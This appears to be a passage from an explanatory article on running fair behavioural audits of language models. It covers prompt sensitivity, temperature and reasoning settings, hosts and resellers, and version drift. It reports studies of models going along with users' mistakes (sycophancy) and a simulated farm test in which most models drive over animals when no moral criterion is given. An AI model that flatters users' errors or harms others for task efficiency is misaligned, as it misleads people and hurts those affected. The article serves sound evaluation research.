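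Agreement between benchmarks offers some further support. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, they should rank models similarly, but often they don't. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds that rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agree much better once every model has been prepared with a method that doesn't need the large fine-tuning set.

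### The refresher generation

Equal fine-tuning is meant to remove the effects of unequal exposure to the test format before the models are measured. Ecologists grow a refresher generation for much the same reason, to reduce maternal effects.

A refresher generation leaves the plants' genes alone, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare fine-tuning to altitude training, which fits better because it also changes the runner. At the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at an altitude of 2,340 metres, runners who had trained at altitude did well, and the organisers let everyone train that way in future.

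Fine-tuning every model beforehand seems acceptable for a knowledge test, because the auditor mostly wants to measure what the model learned earlier. But it would ruin the running example, since twenty models just trained to correct users' mistakes would mostly show how well that training had worked. An auditor could perhaps train them only to reply in a particular format, but even that might alter how readily they disagree. The auditor would also need to be able to fine-tune every model, which rules out many closed ones.

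### Whether a model can and whether it does

Much of the disagreement about fair conditions goes away once the auditor says whether the audit is meant to measure capability or propensity. A *capability* evaluation tests whether a model can do something, while a *propensity* evaluation measures how likely it is to do it. *Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, settings and tools to bring out an ability the model already has, and it belongs mainly in capability evaluations. A model that fails with one prompt might have succeeded with another, so a failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability until somebody has made a reasonable effort to get a success.

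Suppose that under provider defaults model A goes along with users' mistakes in 18% of trials and model B in 12%, as before. The auditor then searches separately for each model, with the same budget, for a system prompt that gets it to check the user's claims. A's rate falls to 2% and B's to 6%. A company writing its own system prompt might reasonably choose A, which catches more mistakes when told to look for them. B still catches more for people who give no such instruction, and A's 2% is irrelevant to them because they will never send that prompt.

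An auditor can switch between the two questions without anyone noticing by changing how repeated trials are combined. If a model corrects a certain mistake in 10% of trials, the chance that it does so at least once in 25 independent trials is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A score that counts any success in k attempts (often called pass@k) makes this model look excellent, although it fails to correct the mistake in 90% of trials.

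For studying ordinary use, the natural choice is to test each model under the conditions its users actually get. For a programmer who sends requests without specifying any settings, those are the provider's defaults, and the differences between companies' defaults are part of what users experience. For someone typing into a chatbot, the condition is the finished product, including its hidden system prompt and tools. Results from the programmers' interface may not carry over to that product, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports.

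Safety work sometimes needs a third kind of condition, a deliberate search for the model's worst behaviour. A model's average behaviour under default settings can look reassuring even when a determined user could easily find a prompt that produces dangerous output.

### What NIST's draft says about comparability

On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, and NIST had listed no later version by early December.

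*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, lists the draft's four principles for designing a protocol as comparability (allowing meaningful comparisons between models), external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation (the draft's term for elicitation). Comparability and performance optimisation will conflict whenever the best prompt for one model is a poor one for another.

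The International Network's guidance, which builds on the draft, deals with the conflict by treating scoring separately from prompts and settings. Every model should always be scored with the same criteria and graders. Prompts and settings should stay fixed when the tester wants to know how a specific prompt works on different models, but can vary when the tester wants to know what each model is capable of.

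That seems right for most audits, although prompting and scoring can't always be separated. Cloze and multiple-choice tests differ in both, and the choice between them changed scores by up to 12 points. The guidance also excludes propensity evaluations. NIST's draft concentrates on capability too, but notes that many of its practices apply to other properties such as robustness. An auditor measuring how often models go along with a user's mistake will find little in either document about whether to fit the prompts to each model.

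## The case for varying the conditions

Whether auditors give every model the same prompt or find the best prompt for each, they test each model under only one condition. On a third view, one condition is too few, because a prompt is a single environment, like a single garden, and a model that behaves well in one may behave badly in another. On this view, auditors should compare how each model's behaviour varies across many prompts and contexts, which is the counterpart of a plant's reaction norm.

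On this view, every model still gets the same prompts, but the sample of prompts is much broader and includes different wordings of the same request and different situations around it.

### Splitting a result into parts

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, describe the result of one trial with an equation much like the one for plants:

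Y = μ + m + p + (m × p) + e

- μ is the overall mean, across all models and prompts.
- m is the model effect, meaning how far this model's average lies above or below μ.
- p is the prompt effect, meaning how far this prompt raises or lowers the result for models in general.
- m × p is the model-by-prompt interaction, the extra amount that belongs to this model on this prompt.
- e is sampling noise, which differs from one trial to the next.

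For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, Y is 1 or 0, and its average over many trials is the rate.

Suppose models A and B show some behaviour at these rates on two wordings of one request, with so many trials that noise is negligible:

| | First wording | Second wording | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Model B | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Average | 15% | 32.5% | 23.75% |

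Model B has the higher rate on the first wording, and model A has the higher rate on the second. A's average rate is 25% and the overall average is 23.75%, so A's model effect is only +1.25 points. The second wording's prompt effect is +8.75 points. Adding both effects to the overall average gives an expected rate of 33.75% for A on the second wording. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction is +6.25 points, five times A's model effect.

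A comparison on one wording still includes the interaction, as a comparison in one garden does, and extra trials reduce only e. An auditor could run the first wording a million times and estimate very precisely that B shows the behaviour twice as often as A, but that ratio might still be specific to that wording.

Higgins, Higgins and Lin (2020), in *From one environment to many*, worked out the consequences for experiments that compare two treatments, such as two varieties of wheat. With very large samples, the chance that a repeat in a new environment puts the two in the right order is

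Φ(D / (s√2))

where D is the true average difference, s is the standard deviation of the interaction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the running example, model A's rate is 6 points higher than model B's. If that were the true average difference and s were 10 points, a single new prompt would give the wrong order about 34% of the time, however many trials the auditor ran. Averaging over ten randomly chosen prompts would cut the risk to about 9%.

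Moderate sample sizes don't help much either. In one example, an experiment with 300 subjects per treatment has a 93% chance of detecting a small difference. In a new environment, that chance falls to 57%, and the experiment has a 21% chance of finding a significant difference in the wrong direction.

### Nine models on a farm

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. When an animal blocks the route, the program pauses and prompts the model for a decision. Driving over the animal uses no extra fuel, while swerving usually uses 2 units. The kill rate is the share of these encounters in which the model drives on. The models almost never hit rocks, which would have lost them 10 units of fuel, so they could evidently use the controls.

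The system prompt came in two versions. One told the model that its team would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and "your morality", without defining morality. The other left out the moral criterion. Neither mentioned animals. Eight models produced results that could be compared across the two versions, and six of them reason before answering. Five of those six had kill rates under 6% with the moral criterion, and all six had rates above 84% without it.

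| Model | Kill rate with moral briefing | Kill rate without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra has the lowest kill rate of any model with the briefing and ties for the highest without it. Mistral Small's kill rate is close to the maximum with the briefing, but it kills fewer animals than Terra without it. An audit that used only one of these system prompts would still be a good common garden, but its ranking would be a poor guide to the ranking under the other prompt.

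A much smaller change also affected the results. The published system prompt contained four bullet points on driving mechanics, left over from an earlier version of the game in which models steered square by square. When Brazilek and colleagues later removed them and ran the moral briefing again, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 39% to about 4%. In the published results, these two models and GPT-5 mini (5%) differ clearly, but without the leftover lines all three have kill rates of roughly 3 to 4%, too close to rank.

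Repeating the original prompt would not have exposed the problem, because that prompt gave very consistent results. When the team sent it again six weeks after the first runs, they got 19.0% from Sonnet and 39.4% from Gemini, both within about a point of the first results.

The team used Gemini to look for the line responsible. Deleting one line at a time lowered the rate only to about 31%. Restoring any one of the four bulleted lines to the short version raised it only to between 5.5% and 8.3%, and harmless filler of the same length had no noticeable effect. So the effect came from the four lines together. Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the lines cast the model as an operator following the rules of a machine, but they say their runs don't settle why the effect occurs.

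### Rewording the same request

Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing a prompt's formatting details, such as capitalization, spacing and separators, could change a model's scores considerably. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing models with many prompts instead of one. Since then, researchers have mostly studied how far the problem extends and whether it affects comparisons between models as well as their scores.

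Small changes to a prompt can change how models rank, at least among open models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made small changes to the questions in standard benchmarks, such as typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. Among six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Even two nearly tied models trading places counts as a change, so the rank correlations are more informative than that figure. Without worked examples in the prompt, the old and new rankings correlated at around 0.65 when the change was padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and at around 0.9 when it was extra spaces near punctuation or split words. The team ran each prompt only once, so some of the reshuffling may be noise.

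Two commercial models in the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, lost 6.5 and 9.3 points on average from the most damaging word-level change, about as much as the open models. Opus lost only 0.4 points from paraphrases, while GPT-5 lost 5.7.

Benchmarks have right answers, and audits of behaviour often don't. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study of how models resolve dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. Each prompt describes two outcomes, in which different people die, and asks which is better. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed this share of the answers:

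| Model | Answers changed |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% |

The study used a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would change even with an identical prompt, and the table includes those changes. The mildest rewording changed 11% of the 70B model's answers, so chance probably explains no more than about half of that model's 20%. All four models are old and most are small, and the largest model's answers changed the least.

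Oh and Demberg also found that a preference for a label can look like a moral view. In the original study's data, the outcome that spared more people appeared as Case 1 about three times as often as Case 2. Llama 2 tended to choose "Case 1" regardless of the outcome it described, and so seemed to favour saving more lives. With balanced data, several apparent preferences disappeared. The models answered much more accurately when one option spared everybody, which suggests that labels matter most where a model has no firm preference.

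There is less evidence on tests designed for AI safety. A five-day project in July 2026 reworded prompts from tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways and sent them to 14 models. The results were noisy, and neither more capable models were reliably more consistent across wordings nor did deeper rewordings reliably have larger effects. In the sycophancy test, though, nearly every model's score varied more between wordings than between repeats of one wording, and presenting the request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy. Each test used only two or three original prompts, with four answers per rewording, so the project could easily have missed moderate effects.

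Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, used far more data. They took seven decision problems from economics and wrote 40 versions of each, keeping the sums of money and the rules the same. For each model, they used some of the versions to fit a simple formula that predicts its choices from the sums at stake. They then applied this formula to a version they had held back and compared it with a formula fitted directly to that version.

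Their measure of loss runs from 0, when the two formulas give the same picture of the model, to 1. It is a worst case, so a loss of 0.35 means that no score on a scale from 0 to 1 could differ by more than 0.35 between the formulas. The average loss over four models was 0.349, but it varied widely by problem. It was 0.05 for choosing between lotteries, and 0.53 for both deciding how to split money with another player and a game about trusting a partner with money. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average loss from 0.37 to 0.33, but raised it in the ultimatum game, where a second player can reject the proposed split and leave both with nothing.

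The study supports the basic claim that a description of a model's behaviour under one wording may fit badly under another, particularly where fairness or trust is involved, as it is in many behavioural audits. It doesn't rank models against each other. The four models were small or already dated (GPT-4.1 nano was one), and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did about as well as the best of them in the three games it played.

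### How large the interaction is

Few studies measure the interaction, the part that matters for a comparison, separately from the prompt effect.

Haase and colleagues do. They asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 answers to each, and scored the answers by program. The total variation divided up as follows:

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
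| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

For originality, the interaction between model and prompt is well under a third the size of the model effect. At that ratio, if the effects are normally distributed, a single prompt would reverse the true order of about one pair of models in six. A one-prompt ranking of these models would be mostly right, though unreliable for adjacent models. But all ten prompts are about a plastic bottle, and the order might change more with other objects or tasks.

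Some variation that looks like interaction is in fact shared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of elementary questions, each with four closely related prompts. Each prompt was given six times to 18 current models. Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing its relatives. In 61% to 85% of the families where a top-12 model had any failure, it failed on only one prompt and answered the other three correctly every time.

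The models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and almost none failed the others, which is mostly a prompt effect. An auditor who happened to pick that version would badly underestimate the models' ability, but the error in the differences between models would be smaller than the error in their scores.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) goes further and reports that the choice of prompt, including its interaction with the model, accounted for little variation compared with other sources. It sampled only three prompting strategies (a plain prompt, one that asks for reasoning, and one that imitates document retrieval), a small number for estimating how much prompts vary in general. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the farm study, in which a new system prompt turned the best model into one of the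 worst, is typical. With the plastic bottle, the models' ranking would have stayed mostly the same.

### Who chooses the prompts

Averaging over many prompts helps only if they are well chosen. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory of how far test scores generalise, defines the population as the set of conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, so the researcher must decide which conditions qualify before doing any statistics. The tutorial adds that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

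Different people can reasonably choose different populations of prompts. A hospital cares about mistakes on medical questions that nurses type in a hurry, while a school cares about mistakes in arithmetic. In the running example, reducing the number of medical prompts from 20 to 5 reversed the ranking. A company can sample its own users' requests, but an outside auditor usually has to invent the prompts and defend the mixture.

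Kelly and colleagues chose their prompts to make models fail. They kept a prompt only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong, and they warn that the resulting set doesn't represent everyday questions. The panel used for writing the variants had three Google models, three Anthropic models and one OpenAI model. If models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, this filter would collect more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models did take the top two places, though that may be a coincidence. Most of the tested models came out after the prompts were written, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

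Even a comparison of many models can cover only part of what people mean by a behaviour. Four of the models in the farm study had also been run on a test by some of the same researchers, in which a model books travel and may fail to notice that an activity harms animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on the travel test and worst on the farm test. Brazilek and colleagues explain that the travel test measures whether a model raises a harm that nobody mentioned, while the farm test measures whether it will pay to avoid a harm it can see. That seems right, so neither ranking should be called "compassion for animals" without further detail.

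### When a rewording changes the question

If a new wording asks for something different, a different answer is no sign of instability. The studies draw this line in different places.

Romanou and colleagues count a rewording as faithful if the correct answer stays the same and no necessary information is lost. In checks with a language model, 99.8% of the changes kept all the crucial information, and three experts also reviewed the types of change most likely to fail. The rule is good for benchmarks, but it is no use for questions that have no correct answer.

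Dong and colleagues use payoffs instead. In their games, a model's choices should depend on the sums of money, not on whether the other player is called "Participant 365" or "Employee 47". They argue that a model acting for somebody who cares only about the payoffs must ignore everything else. But many people would split money differently with a colleague than with a stranger, and wouldn't regard that as a mistake. The losses were largest in the games where social context could be a good reason to act differently, so some of what the study counts as failure may be sensible behaviour.

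*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants to keep the same task or scoring rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By this standard, the four leftover lines on the farm are a legitimate variation, since the task and scoring stayed the same. The moral briefing fails the standard because it adds a scoring criterion. Oh and Demberg's change of labels arguably fails too, because it alters the answer format, although few people would say it alters the dilemma.

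In audits of how models respond to users' mistakes, rewording a mistake often changes how much reason the model has to defer to the user. "I think the dose is 50 mg" and "I'm a pharmacist, and the dose is 50 mg" contain the same error, but the second gives the model some reason to defer. Parikh's two tags, "right?" and "maybe?", had the same problem.

One sensible approach is to average over wordings that nobody would expect to matter and report results from different contexts separately. Averaging across the two contexts would give GPT-5.6 Terra a kill rate of 50%, which doesn't describe its behaviour in either. The gap between two models can also depend heavily on whether they are compared by average score or by consistency across prompts. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts, but by 29.4 points on the share of families in which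 a model answers all four prompts correctly four times in a row.

### What breadth costs

Using ten wordings of each of the 40 prompts in the running example would increase the number of trials from 20,000 to 200,000. The auditor could keep the total down by repeating each wording less often, but the estimate for each cell would be less precise.

Writing and checking the variants can be the larger part of the work. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 complete families. They dropped 64 because too many people got the original question wrong, then 115 more after an audit found ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had drifted from the original. That left 136, less than half, even though these were elementary questions with short answers. An auditor who generates hundreds of paraphrases automatically and doesn't check them will measure the faults in the paraphrases along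 with the models.

Testing many models also leaves fewer resources for explaining the results. Brazilek and colleagues needed eight extra versions of the system prompt to trace the effect of the four lines, and they ran them only on Gemini, so it is unknown whether the lines work the same way on Sonnet. Giving every model a few different conditions takes much less work and can show which parts of a ranking to trust. In the farm scenario, removing the four lines left the two GPT-5.6 models near zero and GPT-4o mini near 100%, and erased only the order in the middle. The top of the ranking changed only when the moral criterion was removed.

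## Whether the same settings mean the same thing for every model

An auditor who wants uniform conditions will usually request the same temperature, token limit and amount of reasoning from every model. But the same temperature can make one model's answers much more random than another's. A more common problem with current models is that the provider fixes a setting, or that something between the auditor and the model changes it.

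### Temperature and top-p

After dividing the raw token scores by the temperature T, the program that runs the model turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low T exaggerates the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring token is chosen more often. At T = 0 the formula is undefined, and by convention the program takes the highest-scoring token.

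The formula uses temperature only to divide each raw score (s/T), so its effect depends on how large the raw scores are. Suppose model A gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, and model B gives the same tokens 4, 2 and 0.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, temperature 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Model B, temperature 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Model A, temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

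B's scores are twice A's, so B at temperature 1 samples exactly like A at 0.5. If the third token begins a reply that goes along with the user's mistake, A will start that reply more than five times as often as B when both run at temperature 1, although both models rank the tokens identically. That difference is real for somebody who uses both models at that temperature, but it doesn't show that A is more inclined to agree at every temperature.

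With *top-p*, another common sampling setting, the program keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.8, A still has two tokens left to sample from, while B has only one.

Lowering the temperature doesn't even guarantee less varied answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a toy counterexample in which a model chooses between two openings. The first (49%) has an almost certain continuation, and the second (51%) leads to another nearly even choice. A lower temperature favours the second opening, so the model faces that further choice more often. Going from temperature 0.5 to 0.1 therefore raises the entropy (a measure of unpredictability), though only slightly, from 1.52 to 1.55 bits.

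For a model with public weights, an auditor can at least check which temperature the host applied. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran their own copy of the model and found the temperature that best fit a batch of returned answers. When the requested temperature was 0.5, the fitted temperature averaged 0.498. This check confirms the setting, but the same temperature can still affect models differently. An auditor could tune each model until all of them repeated themselves equally often, but that would erase differences in how much the models vary, which are part of their behaviour.

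### Settings that providers refuse or ignore

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked seven commercial models whether documents about blood glucose meters met official requirements. Each model was available through two routes, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud, for fourteen deployments in total. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each deployment five times a day on two days. Every request specified temperature 0, but only one of the seven models ran at that temperature.

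| What happened to temperature 0 | Models | Prompts with differing verdicts on the first day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service rejected it, so the model ran at its default | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 to 18 of 70 |
| The service accepted it and ignored it | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 or 1 of 70 |
| The model ran at it | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 or 4 of 70 |

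An auditor will notice a rejected setting because the request fails, but an ignored one is easier to miss. Google's documentation showed that the two Gemini models ignored temperature 0. These models gave the steadiest verdicts, so an auditor could easily have taken their stability as proof that the setting was working.

Gateways, which offer many companies' models through one interface, can make it harder to tell which settings were applied. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. They requested temperature 0.5 for every model, but their gateway, OpenRouter, doesn't report the temperature applied. Two of OpenAI's models accept only 1.0, and the developer of Kimi K2.5 lists its temperature as fixed. One of those OpenAI models and Kimi were the only models the study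 ran in every condition. Comparing either model's results across conditions is still fair if its temperature stayed the same. Comparisons with other models are less reliable, and Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that temperature could contribute to the differences between models.

A full list of settings shows how few of them models may share, even under nominally identical conditions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for the dollar value of flights, flats and hotel rooms. The researchers requested temperature 1 and the same series of random seeds (numbers meant to make sampling repeatable) wherever the provider supported these settings.

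| Model | Temperature | Seed | Token limit | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not sent | unsupported | 2,000 | adaptive |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1 | requested | 2,000 | provider default |
| GPT-5.5 | not sent | requested | 8,000, including hidden reasoning | provider default |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | requested | 2,000 | provider default |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | requested | 2,000 | provider default |
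| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1 | requested | 2,000 | off |

When some models have a fixed temperature of 1.0, as OpenAI's reasoning models do, requesting 1.0 from the others is probably the closest an auditor can get to a common setting. The alternative is to send no sampling settings, which suits an audit of ordinary use. Either way, the auditor should publish a table like this one, showing the settings requested and the settings each provider accepted.

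A quick probe can detect when a host ignores a setting. Mei and colleagues sent 20 prompts at temperature 0 and again at 1, and compared how much the first 16 tokens varied. They classified 36 hosts of two open models and found that six ignored the temperature. The probe can show that the setting has an effect, but not that the host applied the exact value requested.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, instead tests whether the setting affects the result. It ran five models at temperature 0 and at their defaults. It treats the two settings as equivalent for a model if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference in scores, which range from 0 to 1, lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05. This is a better test than looking for a significant difference and finding none, since a small study may miss a real difference.

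A margin of 5 points per model may be too wide for comparing models. If changing the temperature moved A up by 4 points and B down by 4, both could pass even though the gap between them would have changed by 8 points, more than the entire 6-point gap in the running example. A model that ignores temperature would also tend to pass, because both of its runs would use the same setting.

### Identical answers

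Temperature 0 is a poor choice for measuring a rate. If it removes all randomness, all 25 trials in a cell return the same answer, so the cell's rate can only be 0% or 100%.

In practice it rarely works perfectly. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the grouping affects the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Suzuki tested this by running the open model Gemma 4 31B on a single server and sending it eight streams of requests at once. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the grouping, all 350 answers matched the answers to requests sent one at a time. Without that software, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict on 5.

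The remedy made the run 18% slower, and only someone who controls the server can apply it. It also doesn't carry over between machines. In a larger test with the same software on a different model of graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system of this kind, but the comparison with the software on and off is easy for others to repeat.

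Some models also produce identical replies at their default settings. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, left the sampling settings unspecified for all nine models and compared the final texts within each cell. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 23.3% of the pairs were identical character for character, and 68.9% of cells contained at least one duplicate. GPT-5 Mini had 6.9% identical pairs, and every other model had under 0.7%. Jordan regards this as consistent with nearly deterministic default sampling. That reading seems too strong, because more than three quarters of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairs differed, and stock phrases in short replies could also produce duplicates.

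A rate can be accurate even when all the texts behind it are identical. If 25 independent draws match, that is good evidence that the model nearly always gives that answer to that prompt. The matches would be misleading if the service had stored one answer and returned it 25 times, and a customer may not be able to tell the difference. The auditor can report the share of identical pairs for each model, which at least shows where the 25 responses may not be independent draws.

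### Reasoning and token limits

Reasoning effort has no common unit. Providers offer settings such as "none", "minimal" and "low", and in some models the length of reasoning varies automatically. Suzuki repeated the experiment with as little reasoning as each service allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had already run without reasoning, but the change was rejected for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the seven models could not all be run without reasoning.

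Suzuki reduced reasoning in the eight deployments that allowed it, and verdicts became less stable in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's service, the number of prompts with differing verdicts rose from 14 to 42 of 70. Failed answers may explain some of that rise. Luna hit the output limit without a readable answer in 53 of 1,400 calls, and Suzuki counts an unreadable answer as different from all the others. Still, an auditor who turns reasoning down to make the models more alike may change some of them a lot and others hardly at all.

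Token limits cause a cruder problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where the customer can't see it, and those tokens count towards the limit, so a model can reach the limit before it answers. Ford and colleagues wanted only one dollar amount from each call. In pilots of 90 calls with GPT-OSS 120B, they got a usable number from 67.8% of calls with a limit of 400 tokens, 93.3% with 1,200 and 100% with 2,000. Jordan found that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini needed a limit of 2,048 tokens to return anything a customer could see, while its GPT-5.6 Sol needed 1,024.

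By Jordan's measurements, a 1,000-token limit in the running example would leave both of those models without an answer, even though it looks generous for a reply of a few paragraphs. A model that answers immediately would be unaffected. The missing answers would complicate scoring, and they probably wouldn't be random, because the prompts that need the longest reasoning are the most likely to hit the limit.

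A time limit can cause the same problem. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) audited an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models were inaccessible. Sarkar's program recorded any call still unanswered after 60 seconds as a failed connection, so a slow model would have looked unavailable. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause, because the provider had since retired the models.

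In a later check on one prompt, Sarkar tested 11 current models with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then 8,000. Eight failed with the smaller limit and succeeded with the larger. One of those eight took 77.7 seconds, so it would have failed under the old timeout even with enough tokens.

The remedy is to raise both limits until a pilot shows almost no cut-off answers from any model, and to record why each answer stopped. Jordan used 16,000 tokens for every model in the main experiment. Ford and colleagues raised only GPT-5.5's limit, to leave room for its hidden reasoning, and note that their limits do not give the models equal reasoning budgets. In Sarkar's check with an 8,000-token limit, Mistral Large 3 wrote no visible reasoning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 18,255 characters of it. A high limit prevents cut-off answers, but the models will still use very different amounts of computing on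 the same question.

### Routes and hosts

Even if every setting matches, the same model may behave differently depending on which service the auditor uses to access it. In Suzuki's study, Claude Haiku 4.5's text varied when prompts were repeated on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only 2 through Amazon's, with the same version and settings. Its verdict changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic and none through Amazon, a difference small enough to be chance. Suzuki detected no difference between routes for the other six models. These figures measure how consistently a deployment repeats its answers, so they don't show that one route gives more favourable verdicts on average.

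A model with public weights may be available through dozens of routes, because any company can host it. Some hosts save money through *quantisation*, storing the weights with fewer bits. Of the 36 hosts that Mei and colleagues classified, eight used a four-bit format, and two added a system prompt of their own. Some of these hosts also ignored the temperature setting. The gateway that Marks and Vollberg used may send requests for one model name to different hosts or quantised versions over time, so a single cell of 25 trials could mix several conditions.

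To avoid differences between hosts, the auditor can specify a single host and record it, or run the weights on their own server. Running the weights gives far more control, but the result describes a model that most customers never use. If the auditor specifies a host, its serving choices are still hidden, and the host may change them later.

Resellers are the least transparent route to a model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that resell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, then compared the results with official answers from the same period. Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few services,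 the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had changed from significantly different to not, or the reverse.

A flag doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, since altered instructions, changed settings or stored answers could also lower the score. There were other signs of hidden changes. Four services returned requests to use tools that Wu and colleagues had switched off, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. Either a long hidden system prompt or altered accounting would have that effect. Any auditor can easily compare token counts between routes, although the service under suspicion supplies one of the counts. The sensible course for an audit of closed models is to avoid resellers.

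### Changes under the same name

The developer's own service can also change, since the provider can point a model name to a newer version at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

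Requesting a fixed model version, the usual defence, doesn't fully prevent changes in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model under a name that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, and the model's behaviour still changed. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed the same. In June, the model had reasoned before 59% of its answers. A later attempt to restore the June behaviour, with reasoning effort set to maximum, recovered about 80% of the volume of reasoning, but the model now reasoned before every answer. The weights may well have been identical throughout, but the provider also decides how its service runs them, and customers have no setting that controls this.

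A model's verdicts can change from one day to the next even if they don't vary within a day. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Suzuki got the same verdict in all five runs on each day for every prompt, but the verdict changed between the first day and the second on one or two prompts, depending on the route. Testing on only one day would have suggested perfect stability. Five repeats are weak evidence of stability in any case, because a model that departs from its usual answer 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of giving its usual answer five times in a row.

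Repeating a small fixed set of prompts throughout the audit will catch many changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. Their system samples answers to the same prompts at intervals and measures the distance between the old and new distributions. It then shuffles the answers between the two dates many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model version, quantisation and serving software. On real services, stability varied between hosts of the same model and over time at individual hosts.

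An auditor can use such a monitor to detect that something changed, but not whether the change affects the behaviour under study. In the Claude example, a monitor that tracked the unchanged component would have detected no change. An auditor measuring how often models go along with mistakes should therefore include some prompts about mistakes among the fixed ones.

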